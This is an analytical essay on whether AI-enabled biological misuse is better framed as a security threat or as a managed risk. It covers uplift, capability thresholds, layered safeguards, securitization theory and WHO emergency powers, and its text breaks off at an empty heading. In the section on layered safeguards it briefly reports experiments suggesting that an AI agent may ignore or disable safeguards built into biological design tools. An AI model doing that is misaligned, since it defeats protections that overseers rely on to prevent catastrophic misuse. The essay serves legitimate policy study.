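# Riskification and securitization as framings for AI-enabled biological misuse

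## AI-enabled biological misuse and the ways it is described

AI-enabled biological misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to help make or release a pathogen or toxin in order to cause harm. Writers tend to describe the danger in one of two ways. Some present it as a threat to the survival of a country, or of humanity, and ask for exceptional measures against it. Scholars of international security call this securitization. Others present it as a set of conditions that make harm possible, such as easy access to dangerous knowledge or unscreened orders for synthetic DNA, and ask for lasting, precautionary management of those conditions. Scholars call this riskification. The two descriptions can lead to different policies even when they start from the same facts.

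Biological misuse predates AI. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes two earlier weapons efforts. The American biological weapons programme of the Second World War employed about 4,500 people and had a budget of $60 million. In the 1990s the Japanese terrorist group Aum Shinrikyo tried to make biological weapons with fewer than two dozen technical members and a budget in the millions, and failed. CSIS sees this as part of a long fall in the cost and expertise that a weapon requires. But Aum Shinrikyo had money, staff and intent and still fell short, and much of the worry about AI is that it might supply the skill such groups lack.

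AI is only part of the problem. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argued around the time of the 2023 US executive order on AI that even non-experts could already cause biological harm without AI. It also pointed out that an AI-generated design is a digital prediction, which can't hurt anyone until someone physically makes it.

Kaelber (2026) reports in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* that Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, had disclosed five cases in which users hid their countries while asking for help with enhancing pathogens or toxins. These cases are evidence of interest, but they provide little information about whether the users could have done anything with an answer.

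### Language models and biological design tools

Two rather different kinds of AI system come up in this debate, and arguments about one often don't carry over to the other.

A general language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, learns largely from text and can explain, summarise and advise on almost any subject. It could aid misuse by acting as a tutor and troubleshooter. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that more than 30 countries and international organisations helped to guide, such a model can gather scattered published information, fit it to a user's situation and suggest why a laboratory procedure went wrong. It can also pass on some tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people usually pick up only by working in a laboratory.

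A biological design tool learns from biological data, such as DNA sequences or protein structures, and produces predictions or designs. Writers also call such systems biological tools, biological AI models or biological foundation models. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which won its developers a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence. Evo 2, from the Arc Institute, Stanford University and the chip designer Nvidia, learned from more than 128,000 genomes and can propose new genetic sequences. These tools are used mainly in medicine and basic research, and many of their designs fail when tested, but they are improving. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which researchers used one to generate a heavily modified virus from scratch, though the virus infects bacteria, not people. In *Newly created viruses are a warning*,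 Guerra (2026) argues that AI-designed viruses are a reason to build defences while there is still time.

The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for developers of the most advanced AI, distinguishes lowering the barriers to entry from raising the ceiling of harm in *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026). A system lowers barriers when it lets less skilled people do what experts can already do, and raises the ceiling when it lets experts do something previously out of reach, such as designing a pathogen worse than any in nature. Language models have mostly prompted the first worry and biological design tools the second. The timing of the second is much less certain. *Statement on Biosecurity Risks*, an expert statement published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, suggests that designing such pathogens could become feasible within a few years if nobody develops adequate guardrails.

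This division is less clear than it was a few years ago. AI agents, which are language models that can plan and carry out tasks with outside software, have begun to operate design tools for users. Someone who could not run a specialised program can now describe a goal in ordinary language, and the agent may choose the tool, prepare the input and interpret the output. The Frontier Model Forum cites evaluations in which agents already complete the early steps, selecting and running several biological tools. It therefore argues that testing a model and a tool separately can miss what they do together.

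The distinction still matters because it affects who can act. A company that runs a language model on its own computers can refuse requests, watch for suspicious use and close accounts. Design tools come from a much more scattered group of developers, and most are open-weight, so anyone can download the trained model and run it privately. Some language models are open-weight too, so the contrast is one of degree. Bengio and colleagues cite a survey of 375 biological AI tools in which only 3% had any safeguards. A policy that relies on the good conduct of a few large companies does not affect most design tools.

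No one can simply remove the dangerous part of biological knowledge. Knowing how a virus enters a cell, for example, helps vaccine developers as well as attackers. Because of this dual-use problem, every restriction hinders some legitimate science.

### Uplift, evaluations, thresholds and layers

Discussions of AI and biology lean on four technical terms.

**Uplift** is how much an AI system raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task, compared with the tools already available. A model that repeats a textbook gives little uplift to anyone who owns the textbook. If each new model is compared with the best alternatives at the time, each can seem like a small step even as the total help available keeps growing. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), some developers therefore measure uplift against the resources available in a fixed past year.

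A **capability evaluation** tests what an AI model can do, or help a person do. It may be a set of questions, an exercise in which experts probe the model for dangerous answers, or an uplift study, which compares people attempting a task with the model to people attempting it without. Because experiments with real weapons raise legal and safety concerns, researchers often substitute harmless tasks that require similar skills. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of the experts on a question-based test of troubleshooting virology laboratory work. Such scores measure knowledge, not how much that knowledge increases the danger, which is harder to determine.

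A **capability threshold** is a level of model ability at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum found in 2025 that its members had settled on slight variations of one biological threshold: whether a model significantly helps people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat. "Significantly" has no agreed meaning, so applying the threshold requires judgement. The Forum distinguishes capability thresholds from risk thresholds, which set numerical limits on the likelihood or severity of harm. Risk thresholds are closer to what people care about, but nobody can yet estimate likelihood or severity reliably, so ability serves as a stand-in.

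**Layered safeguards** are several independent barriers to misuse, arranged so that if one fails, others can still prevent harm. Some are built into the model, such as training it to refuse certain requests. Others surround it, such as filters on its inputs and outputs. Others apply much later and don't involve AI. The most discussed of these is DNA synthesis screening, in which companies that make DNA to order check both the sequence and the customer. The argument for layering is that each safeguard is known to be imperfect. The Frontier Model Forum points to experiments suggesting that safeguards built into a single design tool are unlikely to be enough, since an AI agent may ignore or disable them.

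### What a framing does

The communication scholar Robert Entman gave the standard definition of framing in *Framing* (1993), as selecting some aspects of a situation and making them more noticeable in a way that promotes a particular view of what the problem is, what causes it, how to judge it and what to do about it. His example is the Cold War frame, in which American news presented civil wars abroad as the problem, named communist rebels as the cause, judged them as aggressors and recommended support for the other side. Readers who accepted this account of the problem were already close to accepting the remedy.

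Entman's best-known illustration concerns an epidemic. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600. One programme would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving none. Both would save 200 people on average, and 72% of people chose the certain option. The researchers then described the same two programmes by how many people would die. Under the first, 400 people would die for certain. Under the second, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. With this wording, only 22% chose the certain option.

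A frame's omissions matter as much as its contents. Entman cites surveys from the AIDS epidemic in which a majority supported the rights of people with AIDS when the question stressed civil liberties, and a majority supported mandatory testing when it stressed public health. Each wording omitted the competing consideration, and most respondents did not supply it themselves.

It would be too strong to conclude that the choice of words determines the policy. Entman notes that a frame in a text doesn't guarantee any effect on readers, who may already hold strong views. Answering a survey question is also very different from making policy, where officials have advisers, rivals and time to argue.

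Still, the people in the disease experiment had exact figures, and the wording swayed them anyway. Policymakers who deal with AI and biology have no such figures, so the way the danger is described can influence their judgement more. Bengio and colleagues report substantial uncertainty about how much AI raises the overall danger, partly because novices still face obstacles in equipment, materials and practical work, and partly because treaties, secrecy and the hazards of publication restrict the research that might settle the question. They describe an "evidence dilemma" in which acting early can lock in measures that don't work, while waiting for proof can leave society exposed.

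According to the review, several major developers released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop weapons. Someone who thinks in terms of threats will take this to mean that the danger has arrived and only private companies stand in its way, while someone who thinks in terms of risk will see a precaution working roughly as intended. The test results don't show which interpretation is right.

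### Threat language and risk language

Both framings are easy to find in recent policy writing. In its paper on bioterrorism, CSIS endorses the Trump administration's treatment of biosecurity as a national security matter and warns that "the time to prepare for AI-enabled biological threats is quickly running out". The problem is presented as an enemy who may soon be able to strike, and the state has to act before then. The Frontier Model Forum, writing in July 2026, advises that "risk management approaches should remain forward-looking and continuously reassess risks". This advice treats developers, together with governments and researchers, as responsible for managing a changing technology with no end date, and it mentions no enemy or deadline.

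The contrast is real, but it is weaker in the recommendations than in the warnings. CSIS asks the US government to fund its standards agencies, test design tools and build a better system for screening DNA orders, all of which are ordinary risk management. In *Deterrence by Resilience*, Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026) write of catastrophic danger to the American homeland and of deterring adversaries, but they too propose ordinary measures, such as evaluations before release, incident reporting, tax credits and monitoring wastewater for pathogens. The word "risk" doesn't distinguish the two framings either, since people who want emergency powers use it as freely as people who want better procedures.

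Other proposals are harder to classify as riskification or securitization. Panjabi (2026), in *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, argues that voluntary safeguards are not enough and that AI biosecurity needs clear triggers for action before a crisis. Triggers agreed in advance sound like risk management if they start a routine review, but less so if they activate emergency powers.

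The first question is whether a risk framing fits the evidence on AI-enabled biological misuse better than a threat framing does, and whether it leads to sounder policy without inviting emergency measures that are hard to undo. The second is whether current governance already uses a risk framing. Developers and governments have built much of their approach on evaluations, thresholds and layered safeguards, which look like risk management whatever they are called. If they are, advice to adopt a risk framing may change how people justify the rules more than it changes the rules.

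## Securitization as the presentation of a threat to survival

Securitization theory comes from the Copenhagen School, a group of scholars around Barry Buzan and Ole Wæver in the late 1980s and the 1990s. Many writers at the time wanted to widen the study of security beyond armies and borders to include the environment, migration or poverty. Wæver objected in his 1995 essay *Securitization and Desecuritization* that they took the concept of security for granted. He argued that before applying it to more issues, they should ask what a politician does by calling something a security problem, and whether doing so helps.

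Wæver's answer draws on the idea of a speech act, which philosophers of language define as a statement that performs an act instead of describing one. A person who says "I promise", for example, makes a promise by saying it. Wæver argues that talk of security works the same way. An official who declares a development to be a security problem claims a special right to use whatever means will stop it. Buzan, Wæver and Jaap de Wilde built a general theory on this idea in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), which most later scholars treat as the standard statement of the theory.

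### The steps of a securitization

Suppose a president announces that terrorists will soon be able to use AI to make a pathogen that could destroy the country, that Congress has no time to debate, and that the government will therefore seize certain models from the companies that own them.

The president is the securitizing actor. Anyone can attempt the role, but some people are much better placed to succeed. In a critique of the theory, Stritzel (2007) takes up three conditions that Buzan and colleagues said help a claim succeed: the claim follows the usual form of a security argument, the speaker has authority, and the alleged threat has features that people already find alarming. Kelle and Dando (2026) point out in *Gain-of-function virology as dual-use research of concern* that scientists have authority through prestige rather than office, and that American life scientists long used theirs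 to limit the securitization of their own work.

The country is the referent object, the thing that the actor says needs protection. Something is a security problem, by Wæver's test, if it can threaten the country's survival by undercutting the political order and so "alter the premises for all other questions". If the state ceases to govern itself, arguments about schools and taxes no longer matter, so the actor can demand that this issue come before all others. An attack that killed ten thousand people would be a catastrophe, but the president would need more than the death toll to show that the country's survival was at stake.

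The claim of existential threat usually has a plot that includes a danger, a point of no return and a way out. In this example, the exceptional measure is the seizure of the models, which property law would normally forbid. The audience is the people whose acceptance the actor needs, who might be Congress, the courts, the voters or the companies themselves. Buzan and colleagues said little about how to identify the audience. This is a weakness, because an analyst who can choose the audience afterwards can usually find one that agreed. Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka (2016), in *'Securitization' revisited*, warn that researchers will struggle to compare rival explanations until they specify who the audience is.

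By itself, the president's speech is only a securitizing move. The 1998 book gives more than one answer to what would make it a success, and *Extraordinary or ordinary emergency measures* (Floyd, 2016) collects the relevant passages. In one, emergency action and breaking free of rules are components of securitization. In another, Buzan and colleagues say that nobody has to adopt an emergency measure, only that someone has to argue the existential threat. In a third, the audience decides. Floyd reads the book to mean that an issue becomes securitized when the audience accepts the claim, and that the securitization succeeds when the actor carries out exceptional measures, whether or not they reduce the danger.

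Floyd would drop both the audience and the existential threat from the definition of securitization. A securitization would then succeed when someone in power identifies a threat, changes course in response, and justifies the change by the threat. Floyd argues that scholars who describe security as whatever people make of it should not overrule officials who believe they are making security policy. That is a fair complaint, but the revised definition is too broad for comparing threat and risk framings. Under it, a minister who mentioned bioterrorism and then gave a standards agency more money for testing would have securitized the issue, and so would almost every government that has acted on AI and biology. The older, stricter definition leaves room to conclude that a government has not securitized the issue.

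The terms in the recent literature can also be confusing. Kelle and Dando use "securitization" as an umbrella term for both the original Copenhagen version, which they call "threatification", and riskification, Olaf Corry's term for the risk framing.

### A construction that may concern a real danger

Buzan and colleagues wrote that an issue becomes a security issue "not necessarily because a real existential threat exists", but because someone presents it as one. They meant that the facts about a danger don't determine which kind of politics people use to deal with it, not that security threats are inventions. Governments handle road traffic deaths through ordinary regulation, for instance, but treat some dangers that have killed fewer people as emergencies.

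People who present a real disease as a security threat still choose what to say it endangers. *The oversecuritization of global health* (Wenham, 2019) compares the security arguments made about several outbreaks. With HIV/AIDS, the argument concerned armies, because infection rates in some African forces reached 50% and sick soldiers can't defend a state. With pandemic influenza, it concerned populations, especially Western ones, and the economic cost of lost travel and trade. With Zika in 2015 and 2016, it had more to do with uncertainty over whether the virus caused microcephaly in newborns, and with the approaching Olympic Games in Brazil.

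Audiences still care about evidence. Wenham cites work by Colin McInnes and Simon Rushton on HIV/AIDS, which found that an audience would accept the security claim only if some real risk lay behind it. So a better measurement of what AI adds to biological danger could make a securitizing move more or less persuasive, but it couldn't settle whether the move would be wise. Showing that a politician has securitized AI-enabled misuse also wouldn't show that the danger isn't real.

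### Why Wæver preferred desecuritization

Desecuritization means moving an issue out of emergency treatment and back into ordinary politics, where people can argue about it and weigh it against other priorities. Wæver generally favoured this, for reasons that go back to Cold War Europe. Communist governments in the East treated almost any contact with Western society as a security matter, which gave them a pretext for acting against their own citizens. West German supporters of détente responded by trying to make those governments feel safer, so they would have fewer pretexts. In Wæver's account, this softened the regimes but didn't bring them down. In 1989 the old appeal to security failed because nobody in the ruling elites wanted to be the one to make it.

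Wæver drew from this the general lesson that those who already rule are best able to declare an emergency, and can do so for their own ends. He also argued that security and insecurity both involve having a security problem, and differ in whether there is some response to it. This departs from the common assumption that the two are opposites and that more security is better. For Wæver, having no security problem is better than either, and adding more security cannot achieve that. This reasoning led to the slogan "less security, more politics!" The slogan expressed a preference rather than a ban, and the 1998 book accepts that securitization is sometimes unavoidable, as when a state faces an implacable aggressor.

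Wæver applied the argument to the environment, and only part of it carries over to AI-enabled misuse. One objection to "environmental security" was that pollution is mostly unintentional, whereas security had traditionally been a contest between hostile wills. This objection has little force here, since misuse is deliberate by definition. A second objection, that security language implies a defence organised by the state, is harder to dismiss. AI developers and DNA synthesis companies control many of the practical barriers to misuse, and a framing centred on the state may draw attention away from them.

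Other scholars think the preference for desecuritization goes too far. *Transformative securitization*, an article on how Denmark and Norway responded to COVID-19, climate change and Russia's invasion of Ukraine, finds that some responses strengthened the executive and narrowed debate, while others, especially on climate, drew citizens into large democratic changes. Nathan Sears goes further and argues for securitizing dangers to humanity as a whole. The encouraging climate examples may be a poor guide to biological weapons, because governments have good reasons to keep details of those weapons secret, which leaves citizens with less information.

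### Threats to humanity

In 1995 Wæver argued that the concept of security referred to the state, and that "international security" had no comparable tradition. Buzan and Wæver's 2009 paper *Macrosecuritisation and Security Constellations* used the term "macrosecuritisation" for securitizations above the level of the state that organise many smaller ones. The Cold War is their clearest case. Once a government accepted that the whole struggle was about the survival of a way of life, a local election or a distant civil war could become a security issue by association.

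Some macrosecuritizations rest on a physical danger to everyone, such as nuclear war or global warming, and a claim that AI-designed pathogens could end humanity would belong with these. Securitization is harder to complete at this scale because no office speaks for humanity and there is no world parliament to accept the claim or grant emergency powers. The audience is instead a collection of governments, which may agree that everyone is in danger and still disagree about who should give something up. Several states might each invoke humanity but securitize the issue at home, for their own survival and partly against one another, which would amount to a set of national securitizations.

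### The international health emergency

The World Health Organization (WHO) has the nearest thing in biology to an emergency power above the state. Its Director-General can declare a "public health emergency of international concern", meaning an extraordinary event that puts other countries at risk through the spread of disease and may need a coordinated response.

*WHO decides on the exception?* (Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen, 2014) traces how the power arose. Under the old International Health Regulations, WHO could make recommendations only about a short list of diseases, such as cholera, plague and yellow fever, and only after the affected state reported an outbreak. This gave each state something close to a veto, and states that feared for their trade or prestige often did not report. During the SARS outbreak of 2003, WHO exceeded these limits by advising travellers to avoid affected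 places without waiting for the governments' consent. Its members largely approved of the result, and in 2005 they adopted new regulations that cover any sufficiently serious outbreak, allow WHO to use unofficial reports, and let the Director-General declare an emergency over the objections of the country concerned.

A declaration removes the affected state's veto and allows the Director-General, after hearing an Emergency Committee of experts, to issue temporary recommendations on matters such as travel and trade. WHO can't enforce them. Governments still decide on harsher measures, such as closed borders and quarantine, although a declaration makes these easier to justify. Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen argue that this influence is substantial. WHO first used the power in 2009, over swine flu. Its alerts and recommendations put pressure on states to buy large amounts of vaccine, and many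 did. The outbreak was fairly mild, and critics attacked WHO for relying on a committee whose membership it had kept secret.

Member states give their acceptance in two stages. They accepted the procedure in 2005, before anyone knew which diseases it would cover, and during an outbreak each government decides how far to follow the advice. The expert committee advises the Director-General but can't grant powers, so it isn't the audience in the theory's sense.

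The German jurist Carl Schmitt, whose work lies behind much of the theory, held that a true exception is a situation no rule could have foreseen. On that view, a measure cannot be exceptional if a procedure for it already exists. Floyd points out that democracies rarely behave as Schmitt described. They pass emergency laws or activate existing powers, and Floyd counts these measures as exceptional when they depend on the threat. Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen reach a similar conclusion about WHO, because the regulations give one official wide discretion to decide that an emergency exists.

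Their argument works well for the decision to declare an emergency but less well for what follows, much of which has become routine. WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) records an August session on the Ebola epidemic in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. In November, after a further meeting, WHO (2026) updated its recommendations, asking for better security and faster research. The regulations also don't require anyone to claim that the survival of a state or of humanity is at risk. Of these episodes, SARS fits the original theory best, because WHO exceeded its mandate and its members accepted this. A declaration today is a weaker case, and whether it amounts to securitization depends mostly on what governments use it to justify.

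Once an organisation has emergency powers, it also faces fewer obstacles to declaring the next emergency and has more reason to do so. Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen call this the "emergency trap". They propose constraining the powers through transparency, legal review and separate bodies that can check the decision. If Panjabi's proposed triggers for AI biosecurity activated emergency powers, they would need similar checks, including a rule about who could end those powers.

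### More than speech

The WHO example fits awkwardly with a theory about speech acts because so much of the work was done through regulations, committees and vaccine contracts. Thierry Balzacq's *The Three Faces of Securitization* (2005) argues more generally that securitization is closer to strategic persuasion than to a promise, and that its success depends on the circumstances, what the audience already believes and fears, and how much power each side has. McDonald's *Securitization and the Construction of Security* adds that the original theory focuses too much on dominant speakers and single moments. Other scholars study routine practices, such as database checks and border procedures, which can accumulate into a security regime without any dramatic announcement.

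If the theory is loosened so far that any routine can count as securitization, it becomes hard to say what would not. Vuori defends the speech-act version partly for this reason. That version holds identifiable people responsible for choosing to speak of security, and it can still take account of context. The sensible compromise is probably to require both the security claim and the broken rule, and to use practices as evidence of whether either had any effect.

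### What would count as securitizing AI-enabled biological misuse

An analyst would need to observe the following.

1. **An actor who can act.** A president, a minister or an agency head makes the claim, or someone else with power over the measures. Floyd classes appeals from outsiders as "securitizing requests", and a think tank's warning about bioterrorism would normally be one of these.
2. **A named referent object whose survival is at stake.** "Many people could die" is not enough. The actor has to say that the state, the nation or humanity might not continue.
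3. **A claim that normal procedure is too slow or too weak.** If the evidence stops here, there has been a securitizing move and no more.
4. **Acceptance by an audience that could have refused.** The analyst should name the audience beforehand and look for a vote, a court ruling or compliance by companies. Silence is weak evidence.
5. **A rule that someone suspends, overrides or bypasses.** Examples would be seizing a model without a court order, banning the publication of otherwise lawful research, or searching users' conversations without a warrant. Funding more tests would not qualify, and nor would a licensing law that passed at the usual speed. A law that a government rushed through on emergency grounds might.
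6. **A link between the threat and the measure.** The actor justifies the measure by the threat, and there is some reason to think that it would not have happened anyway.
7. **A change in who decides.** Authority, money or information moves towards security agencies or the executive, and stays there for as long as the emergency is said to last. If this happens without any public claim of existential threat, it deserves attention, but it isn't securitization in the original sense.

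## Riskification as the management of conditions that make harm possible

A government can take AI-enabled misuse seriously without securitizing it in this sense. It might fund model testing for a decade, require DNA companies to screen their orders, and rehearse for outbreaks, all under ordinary law and without anyone claiming that the country's survival is at stake. The original theory is of little use for analyzing such a case, beyond establishing that no securitization has occurred.

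Some security scholars had filled this gap by arguing that risk was becoming the new security. They thought governments were making exceptional measures permanent and aiming them at merely potential dangers. Corry (2012), in *Securitisation and 'riskification'*, agreed that such a change would be momentous but denied that the politics of risk was a form of securitization. He described riskification as a separate kind of speech act, with its own rules, advantages and dangers, and illustrated this by rereading the literature that treated climate change as securitized.

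### Direct causes and conditions

Corry's theory depends on a distinction between direct causes, which bring about harm, and constitutive causes, which help make it possible and which he also calls conditions of possibility. In a biological attack, the direct cause is the group that releases the pathogen. The conditions include accessible know-how, a supplier that doesn't check its orders, and a health service slow to notice an unusual disease. *What's at Stake in Securitising Climate Change?* (von Lucke, Diez and Wellmann, 2013) gives a parallel from climate policy, where a government can try to contain the conflicts that warming sets off or to limit the warming itself.

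Corry describes work on the conditions that make harm possible as "second-order" security politics, because it doesn't address the threat directly. Whether a policy targets a threat or its conditions affects who is subject to it. When police stop one group, the know-how and the suppliers remain available to the next. A rule that makes suppliers screen every order works against unknown attackers too, but it also slows down every legitimate customer.

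Riskification and securitization also differ in what they do to the referent object. In a securitization, the danger comes from outside, and the aim is to keep the country as it is. Morsut and Engen (2023), in *Interfacing risk logic, riskification, and risk governance*, quote Corry's account of what riskification tends to produce: "programmes for permanent changes aimed at reducing vulnerability and boosting governance-capacity". These changes are to the referent object itself, so a country that riskified biological misuse would end up with different laboratory rules, different purchasing rules and better disease monitoring. Karlson (2025), in *Conceptual framework to study the politics of climate risk management*, lists "long-term societal engineering" among the features of Corry's risk logic. This is a concern because such a programme, unlike an emergency, has no end even in principle.

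AI can blur the line between the causes of an attack and the conditions that make it possible. A chatbot that explains a failed procedure to an attacker is a condition of the attack, much as a library would be. An AI agent that chooses a design tool, runs it and orders the DNA carries out part of the attack, and could be called either a cause or a condition. The distinction is more useful for identifying whether policymakers are trying to change the conduct of particular people or the circumstances in which anyone could act.

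### Three grammars

Like the Copenhagen School, Corry uses "grammar" to mean the form an argument must take to count as a particular kind of politics. He compares the grammars of ordinary politics, securitization and riskification. Each has a political imperative, which is the plan of action the speaker calls for, and a performative effect, which is what the speaker can justify once an audience accepts the argument.

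In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) applied a later version of this comparison to 25 American statements about AI. The table closely follows their version but uses Corry's column names.

| | Securitization | Riskification | Ordinary politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Grammar** | Something threatens direct harm to the existence of a valued object | Certain conditions could lead to harm to an object that people can govern | The object is one that people can measure, adapt and modify |
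| **Political imperative** | Defend the object against an external threat | Govern the object better and make it more resilient | Get the most benefit by trading the object off against other goods |
| **Performative effect** | Justifies exceptional measures, such as secrecy and unconstrained action, in the name of survival | Justifies precautionary measures, including safety margins | Justifies trade-offs with other goods |

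Riskification is harder to distinguish from ordinary politics than from securitization, because riskification and ordinary politics both work through regulation and assume that people can manage the problem. In ordinary politics, people weigh safety against cost, convenience and scientific progress, and a large enough benefit can justify more danger. Speed limits work like this, because every country accepts some deaths for the sake of travel. Someone who riskifies an issue sets a margin of safety first and lets people bargain over the rest. The rule that a lift's cables must hold many times the expected load is closer to this, because nobody reopens it when the building's owner is short of money.

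Counting words is not a reliable way to sort documents into the three columns. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells applied the label "risk" 1,135 times in their material and "threat" only 383 times, but "risk" appeared in both of the main patterns they found. It occurred with "adversary" and "militarization" in threat-based statements, and with "regulation" and "monitoring" in risk-based ones. Two statements, including one from the US State Department in 2024, followed neither pattern and read as ordinary politics. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells classed President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI as mainly risk-based, although it invoked national security and gave AI treatment that other technologies did not receive.

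### Whether riskification is a kind of securitization

Corry keeps riskification separate from securitization so that "securitization" retains a definite meaning. *The securitisation of climate change* (Diez, von Lucke and Wellmann, 2016) instead makes risk "a sub-category of security". Securitization becomes an umbrella term that covers both threatification, for immediate dangers, and riskification, for more diffuse ones. Kelle and Dando took their umbrella use of the term from this book.

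Their reasons appear in the 2013 paper, which starts from a disagreement about climate change. The Copenhagen School judged that attempts to securitize the climate had failed, because no emergency measures followed. Other scholars replied that the attention governments gave the issue, and the modest steps they took, resulted from a successful securitization. Von Lucke and colleagues think the Copenhagen School's definition is too rigid. In their looser version, the threat doesn't have to be immediate or existential, and the measures only have to be ones that people would not otherwise regard as legitimate, so arguments about risk can also qualify as securitization.

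They also treat threat and risk as opposite ends of a continuum. A claim that rising seas are about to destroy an entire island is at the threat end, while a claim that a changing climate may gradually undermine the way people live is at the risk end. In *Variations of riskification*, Barquet, Morsut and colleagues (2024) extend the scale to include ordinary policymaking, with gradations of riskification in the middle.

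Scholars who agree on every fact of a case could still reach opposite conclusions about whether alarming language works, depending on whose classification they use. Suppose a prime minister warns that AI-designed pathogens could end the nation, and parliament responds by funding a permanent testing laboratory. Under Corry's classification, the prime minister made a securitizing move that failed, and parliament may have riskified the issue instead. Diez and colleagues could call the same events a successful securitization of the milder sort.

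Whether riskification is classed as a kind of securitization also affects what people assume about its dangers. Wæver's objections to securitization concern the power that emergencies give to those who already rule. People who class riskification as securitization may apply these objections to, say, a testing programme without checking whether they fit. Treating the two as separate may instead lead people to assume that riskification is harmless. Barquet and colleagues warn against this assumption, arguing that talk of ever-present danger can support wide controls on a population with little public debate.

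Mixed cases are the best evidence for putting riskification and securitization under one heading. *Politics for the day after tomorrow*, a 2012 article on global climate politics, finds that apocalyptic images rarely lead to exceptional measures and tend to promote risk management. The article also contends that everyday risk management depends on larger securitizations for its legitimacy. If so, routine testing of AI models might owe part of its support to apocalyptic warnings. In later work on climate policy in the United States, Germany and Mexico, von Lucke similarly treats securitization as a process that moves issues along a continuum. But if risk management depends on securitization, scholars still need separate terms to describe that dependence.

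Even von Lucke and colleagues need a line between risk and security. In their view, someone who calls a nuclear terror plot a "risk" so catastrophic that governments must avoid it at all costs, and goes on to justify detention at Guantánamo Bay or extra-legal killings, has moved from risk to security, whatever word they use. Corry's separation is probably more useful for AI and biology, because much of the debate is about whether people can take the danger seriously without inviting emergency powers, and that is harder to discuss if both outcomes have the same name.

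### Discourse, actors and tools

*Threatification, riskification, or normal politics?* (Englund and Barquet, 2023) used three indicators to look for riskification in Swedish climate adaptation policy. Kelle and Dando later applied the same indicators to virology.

Discourse covers the words, narratives and scripts that people use to describe an issue and how to govern it. For AI-enabled biological misuse, an analyst would look at whether officials talk about an enemy who is about to strike, weak points that many people could exploit, or costs and benefits.

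The second indicator is the actor constellation, meaning who is responsible, who sets the agenda and who, if anyone, receives exceptional power. Moving authority to the president's office or the security services would suggest securitization, while giving AI developers, DNA suppliers and health agencies lasting duties would suggest riskification. If the department that already regulates laboratories simply adds AI to its responsibilities, that looks more like ordinary politics.

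Riskification's tools and resources include policies, strategies, staff, money and technology, while seizure and secrecy belong to securitization. Barquet and colleagues associate riskification with vulnerability monitoring, modelling, data collection and the precautionary principle, which allows action before harm is fully proven.

Analysts should record the three indicators separately because they can conflict. In Sweden, risk language accompanied ordinary actors and existing tools, and *Understanding variation in national climate change adaptation* (Rhinard, Morsut and colleagues, 2023) also reports risk-oriented policy that governments presented as business as usual. When the indicators conflict, analysts should give tools and actors more weight than discourse, because a company can quickly rewrite its website in the language of risk but must commit staff and accept possible delays to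 maintain a standing team with the authority to delay a release.

Risk management tools can also be a misleading indicator because, as Karlson points out, many organisations practised risk management long before the issue arose. Norwegian local authorities, for example, extended their existing risk and vulnerability assessments to cover climate change. An AI developer with an established security team might do the same with biology, and its use of familiar procedures wouldn't show that anyone had made or accepted a new argument about biological danger. Karlson therefore adds a fourth indicator, which is how the risk approach affects the way people make decisions.

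Morsut and Engen observe that Corry doesn't identify who does the riskifying. They infer that these actors are people with the power to draw up plans and justify precautions. With AI, one company may build the model, describe its danger, choose the threshold and decide whether the safeguards are good enough. An analyst who looked only at the company's language would miss this concentration of roles.

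The indicators can also help with disputed examples. Morsut and Engen use the lockdowns and mask rules of the COVID-19 pandemic to illustrate riskification, arguing that the authorities explained them openly and the public saw them as legitimate. This is hard to accept for lockdowns, which came closer to emergency politics even though the discourse may have been about risk. Openness and public consent don't make an order to stay at home an ordinary measure, and in the original theory the audience's consent is what allows exceptional measures.

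### Precaution without a probability

Quantified risk assessment estimates the probability and size of a harm in numbers. In the simplest version, an analyst multiplies the two to get the expected loss. If there is a one in a thousand chance each year of an attack that would kill a million people, the expected loss is 1,000 deaths a year. If better safeguards halve the chance, the expected loss falls to 500.

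Riskification is a way of presenting and governing a danger. Corry's grammar does not require anyone to calculate how large that danger is, although Barquet and colleagues include a drive to assign probabilities in their description of risk thinking. Morsut and Engen draw on risk analysis specialists who define risk in terms of uncertainty about consequences for something people value, and who treat probability as "just one tool" for describing that uncertainty. The greater difficulty may be that analysts lack the knowledge to estimate a probability, or that they agree on the evidence but disagree about which losses are acceptable.

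Developers can set a safety margin without estimating the probability of an attack. Suppose experts think a model would start to give dangerous help at a score of about 80 on a biology test, but admit that they could be far off. A developer that requires stronger safeguards from a score of 60 has adopted a margin of 20 points. The decision is riskified even without a probability estimate, because it is a standing precaution against a condition that could make harm possible. The extra safeguards that developers adopted in 2025 had a similar form.

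A securitizing move can also include a probability. A minister might tell parliament that there is a 2% chance of an attack that would destroy the state, and ask for the power to seize AI models without a court order. To test how much the request depends on the probability, suppose the estimate fell to 0.02%. In an ordinary calculation, the expected loss would fall a hundredfold, and the money might be better spent on another danger. If the minister believes that survival justifies any measure, the request would stay the same, which suggests that it never depended much on the probability.

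Analysts don't have to treat large losses this way. They can put a very high but finite value on a country's survival, and the estimate then matters again. Officials also use numbers in ordinary politics to compare costs with benefits, so a percentage in a policy document is weak evidence about which grammar its writers have adopted.

### One finding, three responses

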